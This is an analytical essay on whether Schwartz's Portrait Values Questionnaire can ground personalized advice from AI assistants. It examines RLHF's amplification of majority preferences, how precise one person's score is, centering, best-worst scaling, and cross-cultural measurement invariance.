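# Value questionnaires as a basis for personalized AI alignment

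## What value questionnaires measure and what grounding an assistant in one would require

A value questionnaire is a psychological survey in which people report what matters to them in life. Researchers convert the answers into scores on a fixed list of values, such as security, achievement or concern for others, and for decades they have used those scores to study how values relate to attitudes, behaviour and background. Some AI researchers now propose that users fill in the questionnaire so that an AI assistant can adapt its advice to their scores.

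Suppose a woman with a permanent job in a city administration gets an offer from a young company that has money for another eight months. The work is more interesting and the pay is about the same. She asks an assistant whether to accept. A good answer depends largely on facts, such as her savings and whether the city would take her back. But two people with the same facts could reasonably want different answers, because one cares most about a safe and orderly life and the other about novelty and making her own decisions.

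Such requests are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyzed a random sample of conversations with the company's AI assistant and found that roughly 6% of users wanted guidance on what to do in their own lives. Of those conversations, 26% concerned work and careers. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) examined 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found a tension between values in 25% of the requests for personal advice.

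### One policy for many users

Developers usually train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. The developers use those choices to fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a single number, and then train the language model to earn high reward without moving too far from the model they started with. Raters disagree, but each response still gets only one number. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that the procedure combines their conflicting preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks an option by how often it beats the others.

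The last training step then sharpens whatever majority there was. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the optimal result for two competing responses. If a share p of raters prefers response y, the trained model produces y with a probability that follows

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p^(1/β)

Here π_ref(y) is the probability of y under the starting model, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. Suppose 80% of raters would tell the woman to keep her job, 20% would tell her to leave, and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer. With β at 0.1, odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, and the trained model recommends staying 99.9999% of the time.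 A real training run may not reach this mathematical optimum, but it still pushes the model toward the majority's answer.

Slocum and colleagues propose changing the penalty so that a model can give answers in the proportions in which people favour them. The model's answers would then reflect the population more accurately. This would do little for the woman, who would now hear "leave" one time in five whatever she cares about.

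Her problem calls for a different remedy, as a small example from Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, shows. Suppose there are two equally common types of user and two possible responses, and each type gets a benefit of 1 from its favourite response and 0 from the other. Any fixed mixture of the two responses yields an average benefit of 1/2, while an assistant that knows each user's type can achieve 1. As Brodkey and colleagues point out, assistants with user accounts already have some information about each user, because users write custom instructions and the system stores memories of earlier conversations. A single trained model can therefore already answer two users differently, and the practical question is what information about them it should use.

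The gain depends on the quality of that information. In the two-type example, an assistant that guesses the type correctly 70% of the time achieves 0.7, and one that guesses at random falls back to 0.5. Brodkey and colleagues make the general point that when the information is unrelated to users' preferences, tailoring responses to it does no better on average than a fixed mixture.

Personalized alignment aims to make a model's responses appropriate for a particular individual. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes it from pluralistic alignment, which concerns how a model represents the disagreements within a population. A model could perfectly reproduce the spread of opinion in a country and still give poor advice to each person in it.

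### Why values

Demographic data are the easiest basis for personalization. A developer could tell the model the user's age, gender and politics and let it infer the rest. Wu and Bodhwani object that such labels do not explain why any particular person holds a view, and that people who share a label often differ a good deal. The user's past behaviour, such as clicks, ratings and earlier requests, is specific to her, but Poole and Jahanbakhsh consider these signals fragmentary and tied to the situations that produced them. A year of requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas is little help when she asks about leaving her job. They describe values as stable principles that a person carries across situations, so a profile of her values should apply to questions she has never asked before.

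The evidence for this preference is mixed. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), a language model read some of a person's ratings on tasks such as judging hate speech or moral dilemmas and wrote a short description of the values behind them. A second model predicted the person's remaining ratings from that description. The descriptions predicted better than demographics in four of the five datasets that included demographics. The exception was a US survey of political opinions, where party affiliation is very informative. But the past ratings themselves predicted best, and in the four large datasets the descriptions preserved a little over 70% of the ratings' usable information.

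So accuracy alone cannot justify using values instead of past behaviour. Sorensen and colleagues favour values partly because they are legible. People can read a description of values and see how changing it alters the predictions, which is much harder with a set of past ratings. Sorensen and colleagues also derived their descriptions from ratings on the same kind of task they then predicted, an advantage that a general questionnaire lacks.

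Poole and Jahanbakhsh report a more direct comparison. Giving a model the user's demographics brought its advice hardly any closer to the user's questionnaire profile than giving it nothing, with average rank correlations of .133 and .131. Demographics are evidently a poor substitute for a profile, but this comparison doesn't test whether advice that matches the profile is better advice.

### Schwartz's theory

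The profiles in that study come from the theory of basic human values, which the psychologist Shalom Schwartz introduced in 1992. *Model vs. User* (2026) describes it as the usual choice in language-model research. It is also the usual choice in cross-cultural psychology, where the literature review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* counted 34 articles that used it.

Schwartz defines values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. Attitudes and norms are narrower, since they usually concern particular actions or objects. The woman's reluctance to give up her pension is an attitude, and security is the value behind it. The order of importance matters most in the theory. Schwartz (2022) explains that the trade-off among competing values guides what people do, because almost any choice serves some values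 and works against others. He adds that people are seldom aware of their values in everyday decisions, and notice them mainly when two cherished values conflict, as they do in the job offer.

Schwartz derived the theory's ten values from three requirements that every human group faces: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival and welfare of the group. He arranged the values in a circle. Neighbouring values have compatible goals, which a person can pursue in one action, while values far apart tend to conflict. Four larger groups of values form two opposed pairs, with openness to change opposed to conservation and self-enhancement opposed to self-transcendence. Taking the job would serve stimulation and self-direction, which belong to openness to change, while staying would serve security, which belongs to conservation.

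| Higher-order group | Original 10 values | Refined 19 values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Self-direction in thought, self-direction in action, stimulation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Achievement, power over people, power over resources |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Personal security, societal security, conformity to rules, conformity to other people, tradition |
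| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Caring, dependability, concern for all people, protection of nature, tolerance |
| On the border between two groups | Hedonism | Hedonism, face (protecting one's public image), humility |

The number of values is partly a matter of convenience. Schwartz thinks of the circle of values as a continuum, like a colour wheel, and researchers may divide it into as many values as they find useful. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, divided it into 19 because the broader values sometimes hid important differences. In Italy, Spain and Germany, for instance, people who valued the security of society tended to expect bad consequences from immigration, but valuing personal security did not predict this expectation. Schwartz and colleagues tested the finer division on 6,059 people in ten countries,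 nearly two thirds of them university students, and found support for all 19 values.

The theory claims that people everywhere share this structure but differ in their priorities within it. Support for the shared structure is fairly strong. *Measuring the refined theory of individual values* (2022) reproduced the predicted order of the 19 values across 49 cultural groups. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the Chinese questionnaire consistently measured the 19 values and the four larger groups in a sample of 9,590 people. Most societies rank the values in a similar order on average, but individuals differ substantially. These individual differences are encouraging for personalization, since there would be little point in measuring each person's values if everyone wanted the same things.

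Schwartz developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) to measure priorities. It has versions with 21, 40 and 57 items. Each item is a very short portrait of a person. One, in paraphrase, describes a man who likes to come up with new ideas and do things in his own way. The respondent rates how similar this man is to himself, on a scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", and a high rating counts towards self-direction. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, explains that the approach is indirect because people who have never put their values into words may still recognize them in someone else. Ninety per cent of respondents finish the 57-item version in four to eight minutes, so an assistant could plausibly offer it to new users.

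Researchers in this area use two other questionnaires. The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about their beliefs on subjects such as family, religion and politics. *ExpertIVS* (2026) uses a language model to simulate individual respondents' values from their answers to this survey. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is narrower and measures how much weight people give to considerations such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity when they judge right and wrong.

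### Five requirements

Poole and Jahanbakhsh propose to ground an assistant in its users' values and describe the PVQ as psychometrically validated. But a questionnaire is always validated for a particular purpose, and advising one person is an unusual purpose for the PVQ. A user's score must meet five requirements before a developer can ground advice in it.

1. It is precise enough for one person. If the woman scores slightly higher on stimulation than on security, the gap has to exceed the error in her answers. Otherwise the assistant is acting on noise.
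2. It means the same across users. Two people with equal scores should care about the value equally, even if they grew up in different countries or use rating scales differently.
3. It stays valid while in use. A profile from the day she signed up must still describe her when she asks about the job.
4. It tells the assistant something about what she does or prefers. A score that predicts neither her choices nor the advice she finds useful is idle.
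5. It has some authority over what the assistant should say. There must be a reason for her score to tilt the advice, beyond the fact that the assistant has access to it.

Schwartz's own account complicates some of these. He regards values as trans-situational, which supports treating them as stable, but he also notes that people's priorities in a particular setting may vary around their general ones. Researchers can reword the instructions to measure values at work or in the family. A general profile might therefore misjudge what the woman wants from a job. Schwartz also holds that a value influences action only when it is relevant in the context and important to the person. An assistant would need to work out which values are relevant to a question before it could use the profile, and the system that Poole and Jahanbakhsh built includes a step for this.

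Authority differs from the other requirements because measurement cannot establish it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh say they want the priorities in a response to reflect the user's profile, and do not aim to predict users' choices or agree with their decisions. That is a coherent engineering target, but it assumes that a response *should* reflect the profile. As an example of advice to avoid, Anthropic describes an assistant telling someone that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". An assistant that knew the person had a high stimulation score and a low security score could easily say the same thing, even if both scores were accurate.

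### Good for groups, uncertain for individuals

The PVQ does well by the standards of the research it was made for. Most of the hundreds of studies based on Schwartz's theory relate values to attitudes, behaviour or background across many people, and these studies can tolerate a lot of error in each person's score. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* used the 21-item version to compare patients with the general population, although the internal consistency of its scales was only .60 to .74. The researchers had not expected higher consistency because each scale has only two or three items.

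An example shows why this is acceptable for groups. Suppose people's true scores on a value have a standard deviation of 0.8 points on the six-point scale, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5. The reliability, the share of the variance in scores that is not error, is then .72, which is also the average Schwartz reports for the 19 values. If a researcher compares two groups of 400 people, random errors largely cancel in the averages, and the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.07. A gap of 0.2 points is about three times that size, so the researcher can report it with some confidence.

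Random errors that cancel in a group average don't cancel in one person's scores. The error in the difference between two of her scores is about 0.7 points, so a gap of 0.2 between stimulation and security is very weak evidence of which she puts first. A gap of two points would be much stronger evidence. The questionnaire may well identify the priorities of people who have pronounced ones, but not those of everyone else. Averaging also removes only random error. If a translation makes one item sound more attractive in one language, a larger sample will make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

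Correlations raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a value correlates at .3 with some behaviour. In a sample of thousands, that is a solid finding and may be theoretically important. But if both are normally distributed, knowing that someone is above the median on the value lets one correctly guess whether she is above the median on the behaviour about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

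A model can predict a population's overall answers accurately while getting every group within it wrong. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two equally large groups, one of which chooses option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still predicts the overall figure of 50% perfectly.

The circle of values also describes samples, not individuals. Researchers derive it from how ratings correlate across people, and Schwartz included only samples of at least 150 respondents when he assessed how well the questionnaires tell the values apart. People who rate security highly tend to give stimulation a lower priority, but the woman with the job offer may care a great deal about both, which would explain why she is asking.

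## From a person's answers to a value profile

Each portrait in the 57-item PVQ has six possible answers, scored from 1 to 6. The lowest two express dissimilarity, and the other four express increasing similarity, starting with "a little like me" at 3. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022), who tested the questionnaire in 49 cultural groups, explain that people tend to think it socially desirable to find values important, so finer steps are more useful on the upper side of the scale.

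Three items measure each of the 19 values, and the raw score for a value is the average of the three ratings. If the woman with the job offer answers 4, 5 and 6 to the stimulation items, her raw score for stimulation is 5.0. If she had picked the next answer up or down on one item, her score would have changed by a third of a point.

### Subtracting the average

Researchers usually center the scores next by subtracting a person's average rating over all items from each of her value scores. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the questionnaire covered only four values and a man who answers more cautiously also filled it in.

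| Value | Her ratings | Her raw score | His ratings | His raw score | Centered score (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction in action | 6, 6, 5 | 5.67 | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | +0.67 |
| Personal security | 5, 6, 5 | 5.33 | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 | +0.33 |
| Stimulation | 4, 5, 6 | 5.00 | 3, 3, 4 | 3.33 | 0.00 |
| Tradition | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 2, 3, 2 | 2.33 | −1.00 |

Her average rating is 5.0 and his is 3.33. Subtracting each person's average from their ratings makes their profiles identical, so an assistant that received only the centered scores would treat them the same way. Whether that is right depends on why her ratings are higher.

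One person's scores may be higher than another's out of habit. Some people agree with almost any statement, which psychologists call acquiescence, and others avoid the top of a scale. These habits affect all of a person's scores alike, so subtracting the person's average score, known as centering, removes their effect. Centering also fits the theory's claim that people act on trade-offs between values, which *Using Personal Values to Understand the Motivational Basis of Amity Goal Orientation* illustrates with a boss's unreasonable request. An employee can comply, which serves conformity and security, or refuse, which serves self-direction. Her choice should depend on which value she puts first, not on how highly she rates all of them. GESIS, a German social science institute that documents the 21-item version of the questionnaire, therefore recommends centered scores for comparing individuals'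 priorities.

But her ratings may also be higher because she cares more. Her lowest raw score, for tradition, is the same as his highest, for self-direction. If both scores are taken literally, she finds tradition about as important as he finds making his own decisions. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, suggest that some people are more guided by values than others, and that centering discards this difference. They analyzed answers to the 21-item version from 54,673 adults in 29 European countries. People's average rating correlated at .22 with having a sense of direction in life and at .24 with feeling positive about themselves, about as strongly as the most predictive single value did. Centering also reduced the correlation between self-direction and a sense of direction in life from .23 to .11.

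These correlations do not show whether a high average rating reflects habit or substance, because someone who habitually picks the upper end of every scale would also report more direction and more optimism. Borg and Bardi leave the question open. In the same European data, one common dimension accounted for 34% of the variance in the ten value scores and correlated at .994 with people's average rating. Centering therefore removes about a third of the variation in the raw scores, whichever it reflects.

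The choice between raw and centered scores matters less for advice to a single user. Centering subtracts the same number from all her scores, so it doesn't change their order or the distances between them. If an assistant only needs to know whether she puts security above stimulation, it can use either kind of score. The choice can change the result when software compares users with one another or applies a fixed threshold, such as counting scores above 4.5 as high.

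Centering also makes the scores depend on each other, because they must sum to zero across all the items. If the woman raised each of her tradition ratings by one point, her centered score for tradition would rise by 0.75 and her other three would each fall by 0.25, although she had not changed her mind about them. With 19 values, each of the others would fall by only about 0.05, but correlations would still be harder to interpret. In the European data, tradition correlated at −.10 with self-rated health before centering and at −.22 afterwards. Borg and Bardi point out that the second figure does not reflect tradition alone, because a high centered score on one value implies low scores on others.

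A centered score also doesn't show how a user differs from other people. In the typical group that Schwartz and Cieciuch studied, people rated caring for those close to them 0.79 points above their own average and power over people 1.40 points below it. A user with a centered score of −0.5 on power probably ranks it near the bottom of her values, but she cares about it more than the average person in most of those groups. An assistant that knew only her ranking would miss this difference. Population norms would solve this, but Schwartz and Cieciuch decline to offer any because average scores were not comparable across their groups and most samples were convenience samples.

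### How much error one score contains

With a reliability of .65, error makes up 35% of the variance in people's observed scores. The standard error of measurement (SEM) converts this into points on the rating scale and gives the typical size of the error in one person's score:

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

SD is the standard deviation of the observed scores across people. Schwartz and Cieciuch estimated reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when more items measure a value and when those items correlate more strongly. For example, three items that correlate at .38 with one another have an alpha of .65.

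Across the 49 groups and 53,472 respondents, alpha averaged .70 for the 19 values. Fifteen of them exceeded .60 in at least 41 groups. The four less reliable values were self-direction in thought, with an average alpha of .65, achievement (.60), personal security (.58) and humility (.47), which exceeded .60 in only four groups. The .60 threshold is lenient, and Schwartz and Cieciuch chose it because each score comes from only three items. The low reliability of personal security is a problem here because that value most closely matches what the woman's permanent job offers her.

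A value with a standard deviation of 0.9 and a reliability of .65 has a standard error of measurement of 0.9 × √0.35, or about 0.53. That standard deviation is within the range of 0.77 to 1.20 that Borg and Bardi report for the ten original values in Europe. If a user's true score is 4.0, her observed score will fall between about 3.0 and 5.0, or from "a little like me" to "like me", 95% of the time.

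Comparing two of her scores makes things worse, because both contain error. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the difference is 0.53 × √2, or about 0.75. Now suppose she truly values security half a point more than stimulation. The questionnaire will put stimulation first whenever the combined error exceeds half a point in the wrong direction, which happens about 25% of the time. The chance of such a reversal depends mainly on how far apart the two values really are:

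| Reliability of both scores | True gap of 0.25 | True gap of 0.5 | True gap of 1.0 | True gap of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .47 (average for humility) | 39% | 29% | 14% | 5% |
| .65 (average for self-direction in thought) | 37% | 25% | 9% | 2% |
| .90 | 27% | 11% | under 1% | under 0.1% |

Textbooks on psychological testing commonly recommend a reliability of at least .90 for important decisions about individuals. The PVQ was not designed to reach it. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, raising reliability from .65 to .90 would take nearly five times as many items of the same quality, or about 15 per value and 285 in all. At the current pace, most people would need 20 to 40 minutes to finish, and few users would spend that long when they open an account. But the textbook standard is meant for decisions that a person cannot easily contest, such as a diagnosis, whereas a user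 who gets advice based on a wrong score can tell the assistant that it has misjudged her.

An assistant has to work from the observed gap because the true gap is unknown. The raw scores of two values correlated at .27 on average in the European sample. If each score has a reliability of .65, the reliability of the difference between them is (.65 − .27) / (1 − .27), or .52. The difference is less reliable than either score because subtraction removes much of what the two scores have in common but none of the error. For two values that are equally popular on average, the observed order would then be wrong for about 24% of users. These mistakes are concentrated among users with small gaps. An observed gap of half a point gives the right order about 68% of the time, a gap of one point 83%, and a gap of two points 97%. A developer could reasonably have the assistant act on large gaps and ask the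 user about small ones.

All of this assumes that alpha is accurate, but it is a rough estimate. It counts whatever the three items do not share as error, although some of that may reflect a person's real values. The achievement items, for instance, concern having ambitions, being successful and having other people recognize what one achieves, and a person could sincerely want the first two without caring about the third. Schwartz and Cieciuch suspect a similar problem with humility, which borders on two different groups of values. They suggest that a set of very similar items might not capture it, and that researchers may have to accept an unreliable score. Alpha can also overstate reliability because it comes from a single sitting, so a mood that affects all three answers that day counts as part of the person's values.

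Broader scores are more reliable but less detailed. When Schwartz and Cieciuch combined the items into the ten original values, alpha averaged .76. For the four higher-order groups, it averaged .84 and exceeded .70 in every cultural group. One of these four, conservation, combines personal security, the security of society, two kinds of conformity, tradition and face. The woman may want her pension but have no interest in tradition or in following rules, and a conservation score would not show this difference.

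Shorter questionnaires tend to be less reliable. Schwartz and Cieciuch give average reliabilities for the ten values of .64 with the 40-item version and .57 with the 21-item version. Reliability can be much lower in individual studies. In *From Human Needs to Value-Driven Preferences*, a study of food consumers that used two items for most values, alpha was .76 for achievement but .07 for conformity and .01 for tradition. The researchers kept conformity and tradition so that their analysis would cover the whole theory, and report that this had little effect on the results. That may be sensible when studying a sample, but two answers that are essentially unrelated to each other are no basis for saying how much an individual user values tradition.

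### Choosing instead of rating

Best-worst scaling avoids ratings altogether. A respondent sees a small set of values, picks the most important and the least important, and then does the same with another set. Researchers balance the sets so that every value appears equally often, and equally often alongside each of the others. The score for a value is

(times chosen as most important − times chosen as least important) / times shown

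Scores run from −1 to 1. A value that someone picks as most important in four of its six appearances, and never as least important, scores 0.67.

Nobody can call everything important in the best-worst format, so a habit of rating high has no effect and the scores don't need centering. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* used a version for the refined theory, with 21 sets of five items, partly because people who rate values tend to place most of them between "somewhat important" and "very important". Best-worst scores vary more than ratings do. But, as with centered ratings, a person who cares intensely about many things can get the same scores as one who cares mildly about all of them.

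Best-worst scaling seems to be more consistent than ranking. In *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* (Liang, Glover and Hawkins, 2026), 101 adults ranked the ten original values twice in one session, while another 100 did a best-worst task twice, with 11 sets of five or six values. Agreement between the two attempts, measured with Kendall's tau (1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones), averaged .47 for ranking and .69 for best-worst scaling. A tau of .47 means that about 12 of the 45 possible pairs of values switched places within minutes. That agreement is surprisingly low, since people could presumably still remember some of their first answers.

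Part of the inconsistency came from wording. For about a third of the participants, Liang and colleagues switched between the name of a value, such as "benevolence", and a description of it, such as "helpful, honest, forgiving". Agreement was .55 for ranking and .82 for best-worst scaling when the wording stayed the same, but fell to .31 and .41 when it changed. Best-worst scaling therefore reduces random error, but its results still depend heavily on how a value is described. The PVQ may have the same problem, because its security score is based on responses to three particular sentences about security.

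People also ranked their highest and lowest values more consistently than those in the middle. The value in sixth place changed in 81% of the repeated rankings, compared with 54% for first place and 62% for last (these figures include the participants who saw new wording). In the best-worst task, the ten values typically received only about seven different scores, because respondents left some of them tied. A ranking forces people to order values even when they may have no preference between them. An assistant that used someone's full ranking would rely on many distinctions that the person would make differently if asked again.

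This evidence does not yet justify replacing the PVQ, because Liang and colleagues did not test ratings. The best-worst task also collects 22 choices, while a ranking collects one ordered list, and more answers generally mean less random error. Best-worst sessions averaged 8.6 minutes, compared with 4.6 for ranking.

Repeated choices have an advantage for personalization because they show how consistent an individual user is, whereas the reliability of a rating scale is an average over a whole sample. Collins, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Examining the consistency and coherence of values in young children*, gave 329 Australian children a best-worst task with short animations, in which each value appeared five times. They called a child highly consistent if the child chose one value as "most like me" in at least four of its five appearances. Among children aged 10 to 12, 80% met this standard,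 compared with 40% of five-year-olds. An assistant could use a user's own consistency to decide how much weight to give their profile.

Neither format does much to correct for flattering answers. Centering corrects for a user who exaggerates the importance of every value, but not for one who exaggerates how much she cares about others and plays down her interest in power. In a best-worst task, she can pick the more admirable value every time. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, benevolence came first and power last with both methods. We would expect this result if people mostly care about their friends and families, but also if they want to look as if they do. A user setting up her own assistant has less reason to impress anyone than a job applicant has, but she may still describe the person she would like to be.

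### The circle within one person

Schwartz's circle of values comes from comparing people. If it also held within each person, an individual's scores would follow a wave around the circle, highest at her favourite value, a little lower at its neighbours and lowest on the opposite side. A low score between two high ones would then probably be an error, and a developer could correct it using the scores on either side.

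Collins and colleagues credit Gollan and Witte (2014) and Borg, Bardi and Schwartz (2015) with the first tests of this idea in adults. Both teams found the structure within individuals. Gollan and Witte constructed ten ideal profiles, each highest at one of the ten values and lowest at the opposite value. They correlated each person's ranking with all ten profiles and used the highest correlation as the measure of fit. If that correlation was below .50, they considered the circle a poor description of that person.

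That cut-off is lenient because each person's values are compared with ten ideal profiles, and one is likely to fit reasonably well by luck. If someone's ten values were in random order, the best of the ten correlations would still exceed .50 about a third of the time. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a particular user's values follow the circle, even if far more than a third of a sample passes.

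Borg, Bardi and Schwartz used a different method, unfolding, which places people and values on the same map so that each person is closest to the values she rates highest. Although the method does not assume a circle, the values formed one in five samples from Britain, the United States and Iran, with the people scattered inside it. When Borg and Bardi repeated the analysis with raw instead of centered ratings, they needed a third dimension, which mostly reflected each person's average rating, but the values still lay in an almost flat circle. Unfolding provides better evidence than correlations across people, because the map has to reproduce each individual's ratings. But the values have the same positions for everyone in a sample, so the map can fit well overall and still fit some individuals badly.

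Collins and colleagues report that Borg, Bardi and Schwartz think an adult is very unlikely to attach high importance to opposing values. The woman in the example gave personal security 5.33 and stimulation 5.00. A developer who trusted the circle might treat one of those scores as an error and adjust it. This could well make the profile more accurate for most users. But if she really is torn between the two, the adjustment would remove the conflict she is asking about from her profile.

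## Whether a score means the same thing in different cultures

Suppose a man in another country gets a similar job offer and cares about security and novelty exactly as much as the woman does. He fills in the questionnaire in his own language. Apart from random error, his scores should match hers. If they don't, an assistant that interprets both profiles in the same way will misjudge at least one person. The scores are comparable only if the questionnaire has measurement invariance, which means that answers relate to the underlying values in the same way in different groups.

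### The measurement model

Tests of invariance start from an equation for each portrait in the questionnaire:

answer = intercept + loading × value + error

"Value" here means how much the person really cares about, say, stimulation. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers choose a convenient zero point, such as one country's average. The intercept is the average answer of people at that zero point. The loading is how many points the answer rises when the value rises by one unit. The error is everything else that affects the answer, such as a passing mood.

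Suppose a portrait of someone who loves excitement has an intercept of 4.0 and a loading of 0.8 in the woman's country. People one unit above zero on the underlying value then choose 4.8 on average. In the man's language, the word for "excitement" might have warmer associations. That could raise the intercept to 4.6, and people who hold the value just as strongly would choose 5.4 on average. Or the word might suggest expensive nightlife, so that answers depend less on a taste for novelty and the loading falls to 0.3. People who love novelty and people who avoid it would then give fairly similar answers.

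*Bringing values back in* (Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz, 2008) describes three levels of invariance, each stricter than the last. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* adds a fourth level, residual invariance, which researchers test less often.

| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which value | Whether the same values appear in each group |
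| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly a value relates to attitudes or behaviour |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average scores |
| Residual | Also the size of the errors | How precise the scores are |

Researchers usually fit the equation to all groups at once. They first let the loadings and intercepts differ between groups (the configural model), then force the loadings to be equal, and finally the intercepts too. Each restriction worsens the fit somewhat. By a common rule, a restriction is acceptable if the comparative fit index, which is close to 1 for a good model, falls by no more than .01 and other measures of fit also change little. The configural model tests nothing when it covers a single value with three items, because it then fits perfectly by definition, as *Domains of Everyday Creativity and Personal Values* points out. Researchers can avoid this by testing several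 neighbouring values together.

Comparing two users' scores depends on the intercepts. Take two people with identical values, one in country A and one in country B, and suppose that one of the three stimulation items has an intercept 0.6 points higher in country B. The person there will score 0.6 / 3 = 0.2 points higher on stimulation, on average. Centering removes a shift that affects all 57 items, but it barely touches this one:

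| | Stimulation score | Average over all 57 items | Centered score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in country A | 4.00 | 4.20 | −0.20 |
| Person in country B, all items 0.6 higher | 4.60 | 4.80 | −0.20 |
| Person in country B, one stimulation item 0.6 higher | 4.20 | 4.21 | −0.01 |

A shift of 0.2 is small compared with the random error in one person's score, which is typically about half a point. But the shift raises everyone's score in country B, and repeating the questionnaire won't remove it. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.9, about 59% of people in country B would score above country A's median, even though the two populations have identical values.

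Some researchers settle for partial scalar invariance, which requires equal loadings and intercepts for only two items per value. The example would pass, because two of the three items work identically in both countries. The statistical model corrects for the shift in the third item by giving it a separate intercept in country B. An assistant that averages the three ratings doesn't make this correction, so its scores would still be 0.2 points too high.

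Even full scalar invariance doesn't rule out bias. If all three stimulation items sound 0.6 points more attractive in country B, the model's estimate of how much people there value stimulation will rise, just as it would if they really valued it more.

### The cross-cultural record

The PVQ usually has similar loadings across countries but different intercepts. Davidov and colleagues tested the 21-item version on representative European Social Survey samples from 20 countries, totalling 39,596 people. They found metric invariance, but country averages were comparable only within subsets of countries. The questionnaire also distinguished only seven of the ten values, so the researchers had to merge some neighbouring ones. An assistant that gave a user separate scores for two merged values would suggest a distinction the questionnaire cannot support.

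Some of the differences between countries may reflect how people were surveyed more than their culture. In the same survey, 86% of respondents answered with an interviewer present, but almost everyone in Finland and Sweden returned the questionnaire by post. People may well describe themselves differently to an interviewer than on paper. An assistant would at least present the questionnaire to all users in the same way.

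Longer questionnaires can help. The 21-item version has only two items for most values, so one bad item rules out even partial invariance. Cieciuch and Davidov (2012), in *A comparison of the invariance properties of the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21*, gave the 40-item version to 602 students in Germany and 602 in Poland. Nine of the ten values reached partial scalar invariance, compared with seven when they used only 21 of the items. The exception was stimulation, one of the values the woman's decision depends on. They had first dropped some items, such as a portrait of a forgiving person that was only weakly related to benevolence in Poland. A developer who followed the standard scoring instructions would keep such items.

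An exact test may be too strict, since small differences between intercepts have little effect on comparisons between countries. In *The Cross-National Invariance Properties of a New Scale*, Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014) applied an exact test to an early version of the 57-item questionnaire, with about 3,000 people in eight countries. They found full or partial scalar invariance for 10 of the 19 values. Tradition, humility and both kinds of conformity were among the values that failed in every country.

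*Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) then reanalyzed the same answers with a more lenient method. It assumes that loadings and intercepts differ slightly between countries, with an average difference of zero and a variance of 0.01. Two countries' intercepts for the same item should then usually be within about 0.2 points of each other. All 19 values passed, although the researchers had to raise the variance to 0.02 for stimulation, achievement and humility.

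Differences of this size would hardly matter for an individual's score. If the intercepts of three items differ independently with a variance of 0.01, the score shifts with a standard deviation of √(0.01 / 3), or about 0.06 points, which is roughly a ninth of the random error. But some items deviated by more than the method assumes. For example, the portrait of someone who is always looking for different things to do had an unusual intercept in Italy and New Zealand. The samples were also small convenience samples, and the researchers had already excluded nine items that poorly measured the values they were meant to measure. They say it is unclear how much variance a test should allow.

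The final version of the questionnaire did worse in a much larger comparison. When Schwartz and Cieciuch forced the intercepts to be equal across their 49 cultural groups, the fit deteriorated sharply:

| Higher-order group | Fit index with no equality restrictions | Drop with equal loadings | Further drop with equal intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | .953 | .006 | .070 |
| Conservation | .940 | .007 | .068 |
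| Openness to change | .941 | .011 | .107 |
| Self-enhancement | .941 | .018 | .120 |

The drops in the last column are about seven to twelve times the usual limit of .01. For the loadings, self-transcendence and conservation are within the limit, and openness to change is close enough that Schwartz and Cieciuch accept it.

The model for self-enhancement, which separates achievement from the two kinds of power, did not always fit well even within single countries. By one of the three measures of fit, it was acceptable in only 22 of the 49 groups. It fitted worst in the Philippines, in Ghana and among Israeli Arabs, and the fit index correlated at .55 with a country's human development. Schwartz and Cieciuch speculate that people distinguish less between kinds of self-interest when resources are scarce. If so, an assistant would learn less from separate achievement and power scores for a user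 in Accra than for one in Zurich.

Comparing 49 groups at once is a very demanding test. The average age ranged from 19 in Costa Rica to 46 in South Africa, so some apparent cultural differences may come from comparing students with middle-aged adults. Schwartz and Cieciuch did not test for partial or approximate scalar invariance, and they expect that smaller sets of countries may pass. A developer with users in three countries would need to run the test on those three.

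Schwartz and Cieciuch also say that metric invariance is enough to compare value *hierarchies* across cultures. This is doubtful for individuals, because whether someone scores higher on stimulation than on security depends on the items' intercepts as well as on what that person cares about. In the earlier example, someone in country B whose security score should be 0.1 points above their stimulation score would, on average, appear to put stimulation first.

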